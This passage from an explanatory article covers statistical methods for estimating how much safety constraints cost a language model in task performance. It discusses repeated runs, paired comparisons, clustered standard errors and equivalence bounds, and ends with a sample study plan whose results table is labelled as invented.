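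This makes it hard to bound how much a constraint lowers performance, even without sampling error. Reliable soft labels would help. If they show that no model can exceed 82% accuracy, and a constrained model reaches 78%, the constraint lowers accuracy by at most 4 points.

### Repeated runs and paired tasks

Agents' scores also vary when the same evaluation is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve combinations of model, software and temperature ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences still led to different early tokens and then to different solutions. One agent solved 34% of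 the tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts and 16% in all five.

According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis calls for about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. These figures match the standard formula for the number of runs of each agent,

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²,

with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points between runs and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ.

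Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how much the score would change with different ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance into variance between tasks and variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent solves half of 500 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance is 0.16 between tasks and 0.09 between attempts. One attempt per task gives a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. Ten attempts per task reduce it only to 1.8 points.

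Pairing the scores task by task, as suggested earlier for Fable and Mythos, removes much of this error. Suppose a constraint lowers the agent's chance of success by 5 points on half the tasks of each kind, so the true average drop is 2.5 points. With ten attempts per task, the standard error of the average paired difference is 0.6 points, compared with 2.6 if the two scores are treated as coming from separate sets of tasks. With one attempt per task, the paired standard error is 1.9 points, so researchers need both pairing and repeated attempts to measure a drop this small.

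Wang found a similar pattern in real results. On HumanEval, the 164-problem test that supplied much of OPSA's advantage in reasoning, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding repeated attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Running a task again does not increase the number of tasks in the sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compared two configurations of an agent on five tasks. In a single run, one configuration beat the other by 0.054, and a lead of 0.300 on one task accounted for all of it. The author then ran each configuration three more times and averaged the three scores on each task, leaving five paired differences to analyse instead of fifteen.

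Standard errors are also too small when they treat related questions as independent. If a test asks ten questions about each passage and a model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the true standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the one calculated for independent questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that corrects for such clusters. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, corrected standard errors can be more than three times the uncorrected ones.

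*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two checks. The first compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to see whether the method detects a difference that isn't there. The second sets in advance the largest difference that will count as zero. The second check matters for claims that a safety method doesn't reduce performance, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To support such a claim, the whole confidence interval has to fall within the chosen range, for example within 1 point of zero.

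These measurements apply to particular trained models, but how much a constraint lowers scores also varies between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, three runs with the constraint and three without give a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference. Reducing the standard error to 1 point requires 18 runs of each kind, even if the models are tested on more tasks.

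### A study plan

Suppose a developer wants to know how much usefulness a reasoning model loses as its safety training becomes stricter. A study could work like this:

1. **Fix the quantities.** The objective is the share of harmless tasks the model solves in biology, computer security, mathematics and writing, with refusals counted as failures. The violation is the share of harmful requests it answers. The developer chooses limits of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%, and decides that a cost within 1 point of zero is negligible.
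2. **Set the tuning budgets.** The baseline and the model for each limit start from the same weights and get the same compute and 20 trial settings each.
3. **Split the data.** One part is for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. The test part has 250 tasks from each field and 2,000 harmful requests. With that many requests, a model must answer no more than about 4.2% of them to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 5%.
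4. **Train with several seeds.** The developer trains five new models with each of the five chosen settings.
5. **Compute paired differences.** Every model attempts every test task twice. The developer averages the results for each setting and subtracts them from the baseline's, task by task.

The results might look like these invented ones. The slope is the number of points lost since the row above for each point of harmful answers removed.

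| Harmful requests answered | Tasks solved | Cost | Slope | Cost in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no limit) | 70.0% | | | |
| 20% | 69.8% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 69.2% | 0.8 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 68.0% | 2.0 | 0.24 | 6.4 |
| 2% | 65.9% | 4.1 | 0.70 | 12.8 |

Suppose the standard error of each cost is 0.7 points, combining 0.44 from the training runs and 0.55 from the tasks and attempts (their squares add to the square of the total). A band that covers all four costs extends about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.8 points, each way, and slightly more because there are so few training runs. At the 2% limit, the band runs from about 2.3 to 5.9 points. At the 20% limit, it runs from −1.6 to 2.0, so the developer can't yet call the cost negligible. Halving the width of the band would take four times as many tasks and training runs.

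The slope between the last two rows is 0.70, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 each way. The uncertainty is this large because the slope is a noisy difference divided by only 3 points of violation. Putting the limits closer together would make each slope even noisier.

The loss in biology is estimated from a quarter of the tasks, which doubles the part of the standard error due to tasks. Singling out the field with the largest measured loss also introduces selection error. If all four fields lost equally, that field would appear about one standard error worse than it is. The developer should therefore use the data for choosing settings to identify the worst-affected field, and report that field's loss from the final test.
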